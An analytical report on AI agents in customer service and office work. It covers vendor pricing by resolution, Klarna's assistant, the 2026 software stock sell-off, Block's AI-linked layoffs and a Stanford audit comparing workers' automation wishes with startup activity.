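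Intercom now earns as much from preparing a case for a planned handoff to a person as from solving it. This weakens its incentive to avoid the handoffs a buyer has planned, and gives it a reason to encourage them. Intercom still loses the fee when a customer spontaneously asks for a person, so it still has an incentive to avoid those handoffs.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the best-known claim that AI could replace customer service staff. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers about as well as they did. It also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that customers resolved their issues in under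 two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

The 700 figure is an estimate of equivalent work, not a count of layoffs. It implies about 3,300 conversations per agent each month. At 11 minutes each, that is roughly 600 hours, almost four times a normal working month. The figures can still be consistent, because chat agents often serve several customers at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting. But the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how people would have done the work.

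Klarna was preparing for a stock market listing at the time, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, made AI a large part of the company's public story. In December 2024, he told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that people do and that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier. Klarna filed publicly for a US listing in March 2025. While Intercom and Sierra were selling their assistants, Klarna stood to gain from lower costs and from investors who might pay more for a company that could grow without hiring.

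In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people to do customer service remotely on flexible schedules, and he said customers should always be able to reach a person. Many accounts treated this as a reversal. Klarna admitted the problem and made the change while it still had shares to sell, before listing in New York that September at a valuation of about $15 billion.

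In November 2025, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved it $60 million. The company was automating more work overall while hiring people for some conversations. This is what a buyer would do if it had found that AI was good enough for most cases but had misjudged which ones needed people.

Klarna ran the assistant, paid the staff and served the customers itself, so it found out that quality had suffered. A company that buys an agent from a vendor might take longer to notice, particularly if the vendor reports customers who stop replying as successes.

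### Served customers and call center jobs

Surveys suggest that many customers would rather not deal with AI. When Gartner polled 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64 percent said they would prefer that companies didn't use AI in customer service, and their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. That survey predates most of the agents now on sale. In a survey of more than 20,000 consumers that Qualtrics reported in October 2025, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

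These answers don't show that most customers would always choose a person. Someone who wants to know where a parcel is at midnight may prefer an immediate answer from an AI agent to one from a person the next morning. The Qualtrics result also implies that about four in five people got some benefit. The surveys are better evidence that customers want to be able to reach a person when the agent fails, and providing that option is costly for a vendor paid by resolution.

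Some outcomes put the vendor at odds with the customer. Sierra lists "saved" cancellations among the results a company can pay for, so the vendor earns a fee when someone who contacts the company to cancel a subscription ends up staying. The AI agent could keep that person with a better offer, which they might welcome, or by making it tedious to cancel. Human staff on commission have long had the same incentive.

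Call center employment has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026). The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave find other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

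The 5.3 percent fall is small next to Fin's 76 percent resolution rate. This may be partly because many companies don't use such agents, and because the easiest cases took staff the least time. F-Prime also reports that AI handles a smaller share of voice calls than of chats and emails, and companies may answer more questions when each one costs less. The timing fits replacement by AI, but a weak economy or better self-service websites could cause a similar decline.

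### Seats and credits

Not all buyers prefer to pay for results. Salesforce first priced Agentforce at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In May 2025, it added credits, which cost $0.10 per action, and per-user licenses. In the announcement (Salesforce, 2025), Sheryl Kingstone, an analyst at 451 Research, said that most businesses still preferred to buy technology through licenses but that interest in paying for outcomes was rising.

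Predictable bills are one reason to prefer licenses. Salesforce introduced a license with unlimited use because decision-makers didn't want to estimate how many credits they would need and risk buying too many. The license costs $125 per user per month for sales and service. But it is for agents that help employees, which aren't a direct substitute for an agent that answers customers.

Paying by resolution can be more predictable than paying by credit, because a company usually knows how many customer inquiries to expect. But the bill rises as the agent improves. A company with 100,000 Help Agent cases a month would pay $100,000 at a 50 percent resolution rate and $130,000 at 65 percent. To help customers control this, Intercom offers hard limits, and since January 2026 some Zendesk customers have been able to choose whether to pay for resolutions beyond their allowance or pause the agent.

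For simple work, credits can also be much cheaper. In Salesforce's example, telling a customer where an order is takes two actions and costs $0.20. A Help Agent resolution costs 10 times as much, although the credit price excludes some charges, such as those for data. If the agent solved 70 percent of these requests, each solved request would cost about $0.29 in credits. With per-resolution pricing, a buyer with many simple questions therefore pays much more for each solved request in order to avoid paying for failed ones.

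A vendor's incentive to make another attempt also depends on how it is paid. If each attempt costs $0.05, as before, a vendor paid $0.10 per action gains $0.05 from trying again, even if the attempt is hopeless. A vendor paid $0.99 per resolution gains that much only if the chance of being paid is at least 10 percent. A vendor paid by seat just loses the $0.05, so it has a reason to hand the case over early. Switching from resolutions to seats would therefore remove the incentive to keep trying, but switching to credits would not.

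Salesforce now charges by the conversation, credit, license and resolution at the same time. This looks more like an attempt to satisfy different buyers than a return to older pricing. Salesforce also makes money from both human-assisted and autonomous service, so it has not chosen between them on principle.

### How vendors respond to resistance

The pullback test is whether vendors keep pushing for autonomy when buyers or their customers resist it. Intercom started charging for planned handoffs when buyers wanted people to confirm difficult cases. Salesforce offered licenses when buyers worried about unpredictable bills. Klarna, which was its own buyer, started hiring again after quality fell. In each case, the company responded to the buyer instead of insisting on a fully autonomous product.

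This flexibility does not seem to have deterred investors. Three months after Intercom changed its pricing, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Sierra, which also lets buyers combine payment by outcome with payment by conversation, reached a valuation of $30 billion. Intercom and Sierra still promote autonomy, but they have attracted money without having to refuse buyers who want something else.

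Much of the push to automate customer service comes from the companies buying the AI. F-Prime reports that AI handled about half of chats and emails early on, which encouraged companies to aim for 75 percent. Computer Weekly reports that AI also appeals to retailers because they can't predict how many human agents they will need on Black Friday. Zendesk's head of product, Shashi Upadhyay, told TechRadar that buyers should think of AI agents as "a unit of labor". That is the investors' thesis almost word for word, but it is also a sales pitch to companies that already want to spend less on support.

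Resistance from the customers being served has much less effect, because they don't choose the vendor or negotiate the contract. They can influence the product only by complaining, asking for a person or taking their business elsewhere, and only if the buyer notices. Under Intercom's and Salesforce's rules, a customer who leaves for a competitor without saying so can count as a success. If vendors are automating more than people want, this kind of customer service data would be unlikely to show it.

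## Share prices in 2026: the software sell-off and Block's job cuts

Thousands of investors trade the shares of a listed company, often within minutes of an announcement, while only a few set the price of a private startup. In February 2026, investors sold shares in software companies, partly because the companies' customers might soon employ fewer people. The same month, they bid up shares in the payments company Block when it cut about 40 percent of its staff. A belief that AI can replace workers could explain both reactions.

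### The fall in software shares

In mid-January, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for non-programming office work, and later added plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4 percent on February 3 and another 0.73 percent the next day, its sixth daily loss in a row. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) puts the loss at about $830 billion.

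Companies that sell information to professionals also lost value. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell 18 percent in a day, and its competitors RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell by double digits, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. On February 5, Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial analysis, and financial services shares fell too.

A second sharp drop came between February 20 and 24. Many commentators blamed "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on February 22. The essay is written as if from June 2028, when US unemployment has passed 10 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent. Companies have replaced office workers with AI agents, the laid-off workers spend less, and companies that lose sales replace still more people. *The AI Layoff Trap*, which cites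 the essay, models a similar loss of demand. Software vendors suffer early in Citrini's scenario because customers that cut staff also cancel licenses. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction, but it described in detail something investors already feared.

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares recovered a little when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the same companies. The recovery didn't last, and by its lowest point in April the index had fallen more than 26 percent since late January (Jose 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*).

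Cowork cannot explain all of this, because some software shares were falling long before its release. WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork's Debut* (2026) reports that by February, Salesforce shares had fallen 28 percent in 2026 and about 45 percent over 12 months. This implies that they fell about 24 percent in the part of those 12 months before 2026.

### A recovery that left some companies behind

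The index began to recover in late June, and on October 6 it was up 5 percent for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 percent at the end of March to 20.6 percent, and several told Jose that the fear had been overdone.

Technology shares fell again in November, but this time investors mostly sold chipmakers. By late November, the software index was slightly down for the year (Herbert 2026, Financial Times), though share performance varied very widely between companies. The figures below come from Herbert and, for ServiceNow, from AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

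| Company | Main product | Share price change in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | Up 89 percent |
| CrowdStrike | Security | Up 72 percent |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer service software | Down more than 30 percent |
| Adobe | Design software | Down more than 30 percent |
| ServiceNow | Software for IT and other departments | Down almost 43 percent |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | Down 58 percent |

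Investors seem to have stopped worrying about software in general but to still worry about companies that earn much of their revenue from office workers' licenses. Intuit doesn't fit this explanation well, because most of its customers are households and small businesses with few licenses to cancel. Its investors may instead fear an AI system that prepares tax returns itself, which is the kind of product Sequoia wants founders to build.

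### How a forecast about seats lowers a share price

A standard formula shows why a company can lose so much value while its sales are still growing:

V = C/(r − g)

V is the value of the company, C is the cash flow that investors expect next year, r is the yearly return they require, and g is the rate at which they expect cash flow to grow from then on. If r is 10 percent and g is 5 percent, the company is worth 20 times its cash flow. If investors lower g to 3 percent, it is worth 14.3 times its cash flow, or 29 percent less, even though next year's cash flow is the same.

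With per-seat pricing, growth depends on how many people use the software. Suppose the 5 percent growth comes from adding 2 percent more seats and raising prices by 3 percent each year. If customers stop adding seats, growth falls to 3 percent and the company loses 29 percent of its value, even though nobody has canceled a seat. If customers instead cancel a tenth of their seats once and then resume adding 2 percent a year, the company loses only about 10 percent of its value, assuming cash flow falls in proportion. Investors therefore have reason to react strongly to a change in the long-term trend, even before it affects revenue.

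By the same formula, a 26 percent fall corresponds to a drop in expected growth from 5 percent to about 3.2 percent. But investors may also have required a higher return because they had become less sure of their forecasts. Raising the required return, r, from 10 to 12 percent while expected growth, g, stays at 5 percent lowers the value by 29 percent, so it is not possible to tell the two explanations apart from the share price alone.

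Even if investors did expect slower growth, they may not have expected job losses to cause it. Jose attributes the sell-off to fear that companies could use AI to build their own applications more cheaply. A company that writes its own sales software cancels its Salesforce seats without dismissing any salespeople. *The SaaS-Pocalypse Opportunity*, by PitchBook's Torrijos and George (2026), attributes the sell-off to fear that customers were eliminating seats along with the employees who used them. Both fears lower g, so the sell-off is only partial evidence of what investors believe about replacing workers.

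### How software companies responded

Salesforce responded partly by buying companies that automate customer service. After buying Fin, it agreed in November to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta. Torrijos and George had predicted in May that established software companies would buy startups built around agents, either to survive or to speed up their own transition. Salesforce also began charging for solved cases in June. It already sold agents before the sell-off, so falling share prices may have sped up this strategy but didn't start it.

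In December, Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets employees update sales records by talking to ChatGPT. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the launch followed similar links with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Employees may open Salesforce less often as a result, but the AI still depends on the company's data and permissions. Salesforce is betting that customers will keep paying for the records even if they stop using its interface.

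Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has told investors that seats and agents can grow together. On the December earnings call, he described customers' seats as "durable" and reported rapidly growing use of the company's AI products. Revenue had risen 13 percent from a year earlier, to $11.63 billion, more than analysts expected. A few days before the call, an analyst had told MarketWatch that even a modestly better result than expected should be enough to lift the shares. But the company forecast growth of only 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter, and the shares fell more than 10 percent after hours.

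Investors had reacted in much the same way to ServiceNow and Workday. ServiceNow raised its target for AI sales in October, but its shares fell 19 percent because contract growth had slowed, according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. Workday's AI sales tripled, but its shares fell 7 percent. Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*, suggests the reason may be a remark by its finance chief about early renewals. Early renewals leave a vendor with fewer to sign the following year.

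These reactions suggest that investors want total revenue to grow and don't reward AI for its own sake. AI sales that merely replace seat sales don't add to that total. The demand for growth still gives vendors another reason to seek the money their customers spend on wages.

### Whether customers had asked for the changes

Some customers wanted to pay by outcome, as the Madrona survey found, but others preferred the predictable cost of licenses. Customers were asking for more choice, not for vendors to stop selling per-seat licenses.

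There is less evidence that customers had cut seats on a large scale. Salesforce's revenue was still growing, although some of the growth came from acquisitions, and higher prices can raise revenue even as the number of seats falls. Benioff also said contracts had become longer in every customer segment. A customer that expected to replace its sales staff would be unlikely to sign a longer contract for their software without a large discount.

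The weaker forecasts could be an early sign of cuts, but slower growth could also result from competition or from customers moving money to other AI products. Salesforce expected the revenue it had under contract for the next 12 months to grow by 9 percent, when analysts had hoped for 11 percent. Investors didn't need to expect a collapse for share prices to fall sharply. By the formula above, a 10 percent fall in the share price corresponds to lowering g from 5 percent to about 4.4 percent.

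Investors marked down software companies months before there was good evidence that customers were canceling seats. This is normal, because share prices are forecasts. But vendors had to respond as if the forecast were already true, since a low share price makes acquisitions and share-based pay more expensive. The forecast may also have been early. Torrijos and George expect agents to be ready for widespread use at large companies by late 2027, and an investment strategist told Jose that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of that year.

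### Block's announcement

Block owns Square, which processes payments for shops, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. On February 26, 2026, two days after the second drop in software shares, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut more than 4,000 of its about 10,000 jobs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Dorsey wrote to shareholders. He said a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools could do more and do it better.

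Block's shares closed at $54.53 that day and rose about 26 percent, to nearly $69, in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2026). Analysts told Fortune that investors were buying because the job cuts would make the company more profitable.

The same layoffs were bad news for Block's software suppliers. If each departing employee had used one $1,200-a-year license, as in PitchBook's example of per-seat pricing, the suppliers would lose $4.8 million a year in revenue, which would be a small extra saving for Block.

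The savings on pay could account for the entire rise. Suppose each job cost Block $225,000 a year, including benefits and shares. Cutting 4,000 jobs would save $900 million a year, which is worth $9 billion before tax with r at 10 percent and no growth. Block had roughly 600 million shares, so a rise of about $14.50 per share added $8.7 billion to its market value. Even if investors didn't expect AI to improve Block's products, they could justify the rise by believing that Block could keep its revenue with far fewer people. The claim about AI made that easier to believe.

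### The results published on the same day

Block reported its quarterly results along with the job cuts, so the rise in its shares cannot be credited to the cuts alone. Results for the past quarter were close to analysts' expectations. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) gives adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share, one cent above expectations, and revenue of $6.25 billion, slightly below.

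Whale Alert's *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of workforce in AI-driven restructuring* reports that Block also raised its forecast of gross profit for the full year. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service. It leaves out the pay of most programmers and managers, so cutting their jobs does not raise it. The higher forecast was therefore good news separate from the job cuts, and it probably explains some of the 26 percent rise in the share price. We can't tell how much from one company on one evening.

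### Whether AI was an excuse

There is good reason to suspect that Block would have cut many of these jobs anyway. It had been restructuring since 2024, with repeated smaller job cuts, while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). On February 7, less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that it was already cutting up to a tenth of its staff. AI tools did not improve enough in those three weeks to explain the increase from a tenth to nearly half, so Block either was already planning the larger cut or decided on it for reasons other than the technology.

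Dorsey also admitted that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, when it built separate organizations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in mid-2024, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*, which adds that Block had not blamed AI for any of its earlier layoffs. If the correction was complete, overhiring cannot explain the 2026 cuts. But outsiders cannot easily check whether it was, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to new technology rather than past mistakes. Torrijos and George leave open whether the layoffs at Block and Oracle were a response to AI or a correction of bloated organizations.

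The two explanations can both be partly right. Block had built its own AI agent, Goose, and had more experience with such tools than most companies. A company with good coding agents and too many managers could cut both surplus jobs and jobs that AI had made unnecessary, and even its executives might not know how many of each they had cut.

### What happened to Block afterwards

Block kept growing after the job cuts. In August, Dorsey said that the company was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier, to $3.23 billion, and adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million. Block's shares gained 15 percent the day after it reported these results and closed at $87.63, 61 percent above their price before the February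 announcement.

商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes the results as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the departed staff. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew 40 percent to $19 billion.

The published figures mostly support the second explanation. Gross profit rose by about $580 million. According to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026), losses on loans and payments rose by about $240 million, to $601.7 million. The difference accounts for about $340 million of the $443 million increase in operating income. The remaining $100 million or so must have come from lower costs elsewhere, including an 11 percent fall in spending on product development.

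At that rate, Block's other costs fell by $400 million a year, less than half the $900 million in the example. The cuts may have saved more, since costs would probably have grown without them, and Block may have spent part of the savings on AI. But its business was growing quickly for reasons that had little to do with the size of its staff. The results show that Block could lose 40 percent of its employees and keep growing for at least two quarters, but not that AI did the missing employees' work. Some damage from cutting too deeply, such as bad loans or neglected software, could take years to appear.

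### How share prices can create demand for AI

A rise in share price like Block's gives other executives a reason to cut jobs too. Most are paid partly in shares, and a chief executive who holds $20 million of them would gain $5 million from a 25 percent rise. Directors and large shareholders may also ask why the company hasn't made similar cuts. To get a similar rise, an executive has to persuade investors that fewer people can run the business, and buying AI agents helps persuade them.

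Layoffs can create demand for AI even when AI was only an excuse for them. The company still has most of its old work, and the remaining employees cannot do all of it. A copilot that saves each of them an hour a day may not make up for the 40 percent who were laid off. An agent that finishes the work alone is more attractive, and the company can pay for it with the money saved on salaries. The vendor then reports the sale to its investors as evidence that customers want autonomous products.

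The customer in this example wants the product because it is short of staff, and it is short of staff partly because its executives expected investors to reward layoffs. This makes it harder to test whether investors push AI developers beyond what buyers want, since investors also influence the buyers.

Dorsey has encouraged other companies to follow. In February, he predicted that most would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*), and in August he said that other businesses could copy Block's approach. By November, Block was also selling other companies the AI tools it had developed for its own staff, through a new platform called Builderlab. It expected its first direct revenue from these tools in the fourth quarter, and Dorsey said the opportunity was far larger than Block itself.

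The number of companies that have responded to this incentive is uncertain, and Dorsey's prediction isn't evidence that they have. In the Madrona survey, more companies had slowed or frozen hiring because of AI than had reduced their headcount. A company that quietly leaves jobs unfilled gets no jump in its share price from an announcement, so many employers must have other reasons to hire less, such as to save money. Investors probably have the most influence on listed companies whose shares have done badly, as Block's had before February.

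### Evidence from larger samples

Economists measure reactions like these with event studies. They estimate how much a share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and subtract this from its actual movement to get the abnormal return. They then add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often from the day before the event to the day after.

The economists Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock examined thousands of layoff announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999 and found that share prices tended to fall slightly, though less so in later years. Layoffs are often a sign that a company is selling less than it had hoped, which can outweigh the savings. Block's 26 percent rise was extraordinary by comparison, and an ordinary layoff would probably not produce the same result.

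Investors might react differently to layoffs when a company cites AI, because it suggests that the company is cutting jobs from a position of strength. To test this, researchers would need to compare layoffs blamed on AI with others of similar size, leaving out companies that published results on the same day. Larger share-price gains for the companies that cite AI would suggest that investors are responding to the explanation as well as the savings. The test would exclude Block, which announced its job cuts and its results together.

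In 2023, the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by about 0.4 percentage points a day, or roughly 4 points in total. Investors apparently expected employers to gain from AI that could do their staff's work, whether by replacing people or by making them more productive.

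Companies that sell labor fared worse in 2026. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined three-day windows around AI news for technology service vendors, financial companies that use AI, and a control group. Around February 24, share prices fell most among companies whose revenue depends on slow, expensive work to modernize old computer systems. An AI system that can quickly rewrite old code threatens that revenue, just as an agent that replaces salespeople threatens revenue from software sold per user.

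The study is exploratory, and its trading figures make it harder to attribute the falls to AI. Trading in the service vendors' shares was about twice the normal level around February 24, but so was trading in the control group. Something was affecting the whole market that week. A labor market report on March 5 had almost no effect on the vendors' shares, while the financial companies' shares fell.

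*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers many more companies, in several countries. It ranks them by how closely their shares moved with AI-related shares over the previous 13 weeks, and compares the returns of the top and bottom fifths around major model releases. The companies most closely tied to AI earned higher returns, and the gap was wider around releases, but an important part of it built up gradually at other times. Investors clearly respond to new models. But a company's shares can move with AI-related shares because it sells chips, rents out data centers or expects to employ fewer people, and the ranking does not distinguish between these reasons.

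## Worker wishes compared with startup funding: the Stanford audit

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers which of their job tasks they would like to automate, and compared the answers with what startups were building. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) report in *Future of Work with AI Agents* that 41 percent of the matches between AI startups and tasks involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

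About 44 percent of all the tasks in the study were of this kind, so startups would have produced a similar figure by picking tasks at random. The audit is therefore better evidence that investors ignore workers' wishes than that they invest against those wishes.

### How the researchers chose tasks and people

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, divides 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Shao and colleagues kept the tasks that people do at least monthly and that an AI model judged could be done on a computer. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. One of these tasks, for credit analysts, is to study financial statements and work out how risky it would be to lend someone money.

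Between January and May 2025, the researchers recruited 1,678 workers, most of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The workers supplied 7,016 ratings. The researchers then dropped every occupation with fewer than 10 participants, which left 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. The sample resembles the US workforce in the sectors it covers but is somewhat younger.

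Each worker began with a short spoken interview about their job and rated only tasks they had done themselves. They considered how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job. They then answered the main question, which was how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how far existing AI could automate the tasks, with at least two rating each one. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

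### What workers would hand over

Workers gave 46.1 percent of the tasks an average score above 3. They felt strongly about few tasks. Only 7 percent averaged 4 or more and 6 percent averaged 2 or less.

Tax preparers most wanted AI to schedule their appointments (5 out of 5), and payroll clerks wanted it to correct past pay errors (4.6). Ticket agents did not want it to trace lost baggage (1.5), and editors did not want it to write stories (1.6). In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks scored above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

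When workers were open to automating a task, their most common reason, given in 69 percent of cases, was that it would free up time for more valuable work. This assumes they would keep their jobs, which is up to their employers.

The researchers also used a five-level Human Agency Scale to measure how much human involvement each task should have. At H1, the AI system handles the task alone. At H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, at H4 the AI can't succeed without human input, and at H5 it needs a person continuously. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the gap was two levels for 16.4 percent of tasks.

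Workers rated how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues treat their answers as wishes. A worker who chose H4 may have been predicting that the AI would fail without help. The gap could therefore mean that workers underestimate AI, or that the experts underestimate what the job requires.

### The four zones

Combining the workers' desire for automation with the experts' ratings of AI produces four zones.

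| Zone | Do workers want AI to do the task? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | Yes | Yes | 43.1 percent |
| Automation "Red Light" | No | Yes | 31.6 percent |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7 percent |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6 percent |

The two zones of high desire contain 55.8 percent of tasks, more than the 46.1 percent that scored above 3, probably because the zones include tasks that averaged exactly 3.

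Scheduling a tax preparer's appointments fits the Green Light zone. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists monitoring budgets and creating production schedules as R&D Opportunity tasks. Its examples from the two zones where workers have little desire for automation are preparing meeting agendas and writing creative content. AI could already draft an agenda in early 2025, so that task fits the Red Light zone. Tracing a lost suitcase, which may require contacting several airlines, fits the Low Priority zone better.

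The capability ratings are now out of date. One mathematician told the researchers that AI was useless "at this moment", which is no longer true. As AI improves, R&D Opportunity tasks move into the Green Light zone and Low Priority tasks move into the Red Light zone. If AI could do every task on the list and workers' wishes stayed the same, 44.2 percent of tasks would be in the Red Light zone.

### How the researchers matched startups to tasks

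Y Combinator is a startup accelerator, a firm that invests in and advises very young companies. On April 28, 2025, Shao and colleagues collected its list of 5,156 companies and used a language model to identify the AI companies among them, finding 1,723. For each AI company and task, they then used the model to judge whether people who do that task were a main or explicitly intended group of users. One company could match many tasks.

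The 41 percent is a share of these matches between companies and tasks, so a company that matches 10 tasks counts 10 times. Stanford HAI instead reports it as a share of tasks, and Shao and colleagues themselves describe it in one place as a share of companies.

Tasks that workers didn't want automated made up 44.2 percent of tasks and 41.0 percent of matches, so they averaged about 12 percent fewer matches each than tasks workers did want automated. The researchers found no significant difference between zones in the number of companies per task, so startups leaned very slightly toward workers' wishes, if at all.

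Occupation made a bigger difference, with matches concentrated in software development and business analysis. The top five occupations included programmers, software testers and managers of computer systems. Founders may build for people whose work they understand, or for departments that already buy a lot of software.

The appendix tracks new Y Combinator companies from 2006 to April 2025. Their number grew very quickly, but in parallel across all four zones. If investors' growing interest in replacing labor had pushed startups toward tasks workers did not want automated, the two low-desire zones should have grown faster. However, the data end 11 months before Sequoia published its case for autopilots. The appendix also sorts companies from as early as 2006 by what workers wanted in 2025.

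### Problems with the comparison

The matching method is better at finding copilots than autopilots. Harvey's main users are lawyers, so a company like it would match lawyers' tasks. A company like Crosby, which sells finished contracts to businesses, might not match them, because its customers aren't lawyers. So the audit could overlook the products that replace workers most directly. If those products are concentrated in unwelcome tasks, the 41 percent figure is too low.

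The figure could also overstate how many products are unwelcome. A graphic designer who doesn't want AI to create illustrations might welcome a tool that sorts drafts. The model would match that tool to the designer's work, and if the task had a low score, the match would count toward the 41 percent.

The ratings are noisy. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of the variation in desire for automation was between tasks. The rest was mostly disagreement among people rating the same task. Tasks averaged at most about eight ratings each. With eight ratings, a task whose true average among all workers was 3.2 would score below 3 in the study about three times in 10. Errors like these would have made startups look more evenly spread than they were, even if they had followed workers' wishes closely.

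The researchers checked this by keeping only the 238 tasks on which workers agreed relatively well and felt more strongly. The zones of low desire then held 46.2 percent of tasks, close to the original 44.2 percent. This supports the estimate of the zones' size, but it doesn't show that the other 606 tasks were in the right zones.

Counting companies instead of dollars matters less within Y Combinator because each company received a fixed $500,000, according to *Follow the money* (2024), which used the same list to measure occupations' exposure to AI. But most funding comes later and goes to a few companies. Harvey's $550 million round in September 2026 equaled 1,100 of Y Combinator's investments. The list also leaves out Anthropic, Microsoft and the venture capital that never passes through an accelerator. If large investors strongly prefer products that replace workers, a count of young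 companies could easily fail to show it.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer data on startups. Li and colleagues selected 35 occupations whose workers wanted more automation and found that 2,089 of 2,283 AI-related Y Combinator companies, or 92 percent, matched at least one of them. This result is consistent with the earlier 41 percent figure, because a company can match both welcome and unwelcome tasks. It can't show whether funding has moved toward unwelcome tasks, because Li and colleagues left out occupations whose workers had little desire for automation.

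Across the 35 occupations, those where AI agents performed worse on Li and colleagues' tests tended to have more startups. They interpret this as startups focusing on work that workers want help with and AI can't yet do well. But with so few occupations, the correlation of -0.34 is only just distinguishable from chance. Startups also focused more than academic researchers did on customer service representatives and financial managers, which is consistent with investors looking for large payrolls.

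### Later surveys

Later surveys support parts of the audit, but none repeats the full comparison with startups. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers the same question about automation. The workers rated 171 tasks, including how pointless each one felt. Their desire for automation rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness.

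This suggests a reason why funding might not follow workers' wishes. One sign of a pointless task in the survey was that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it. An employer has little reason to pay much for AI to do such a task, unless the law requires it. Startups need buyers, so they are drawn to tasks that matter to the business, which are often the ones workers would rather keep.

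Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found a similar pattern using patents. They defined a task as exposed to AI if it ranked in the top quarter of an index built from AI patents. Workers associated the exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal relationships. Patents may be a better guide to where companies direct their research than a list of startups. But exposure includes tasks that AI would only speed up, and a programmer may be happier writing code with an assistant than without one. This study and the previous one also apparently used the same 202 workers, so their results are not independent.

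What people want also depends on how good they think AI is. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 survey of 2,357 US adults by Simon Friis and James Riley. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58 percent if AI could do the job better than people and for less money. Even then, they rejected automating a few occupations, such as clergy and childcare workers. Most respondents were judging other people's jobs, and it is easier to support automating those than one's own. Still, workers might be more enthusiastic if someone repeated the Stanford audit with the AI of late 2026.

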